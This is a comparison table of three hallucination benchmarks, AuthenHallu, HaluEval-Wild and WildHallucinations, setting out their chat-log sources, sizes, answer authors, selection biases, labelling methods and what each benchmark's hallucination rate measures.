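| | AuthenHallu | HaluEval-Wild | WildHallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ShareGPT | WildChat |
| Kept from the log | Question and original answer | Question | Names |
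| Size | 800 answers | 500 questions | 7,917 names |
| Who writes the answers | 25 models from 2023, in real use | The model under test | The model under test |
| Main selection bias | Typical questions in short English dialogues | Shared conversations, then questions that a weak model got wrong | Real, unambiguous names with web pages |
| Labels | People, for each answer | GPT-4, for each answer | Automatic, for each claim |
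| How to test a probe | Replay Vicuna-13B's answers, or use an observer | Generate and label new answers | Generate and label new answers |
| What its hallucination rate describes | The selected answers from 2023 | Performance on deliberately hard questions | Accuracy of short descriptions |
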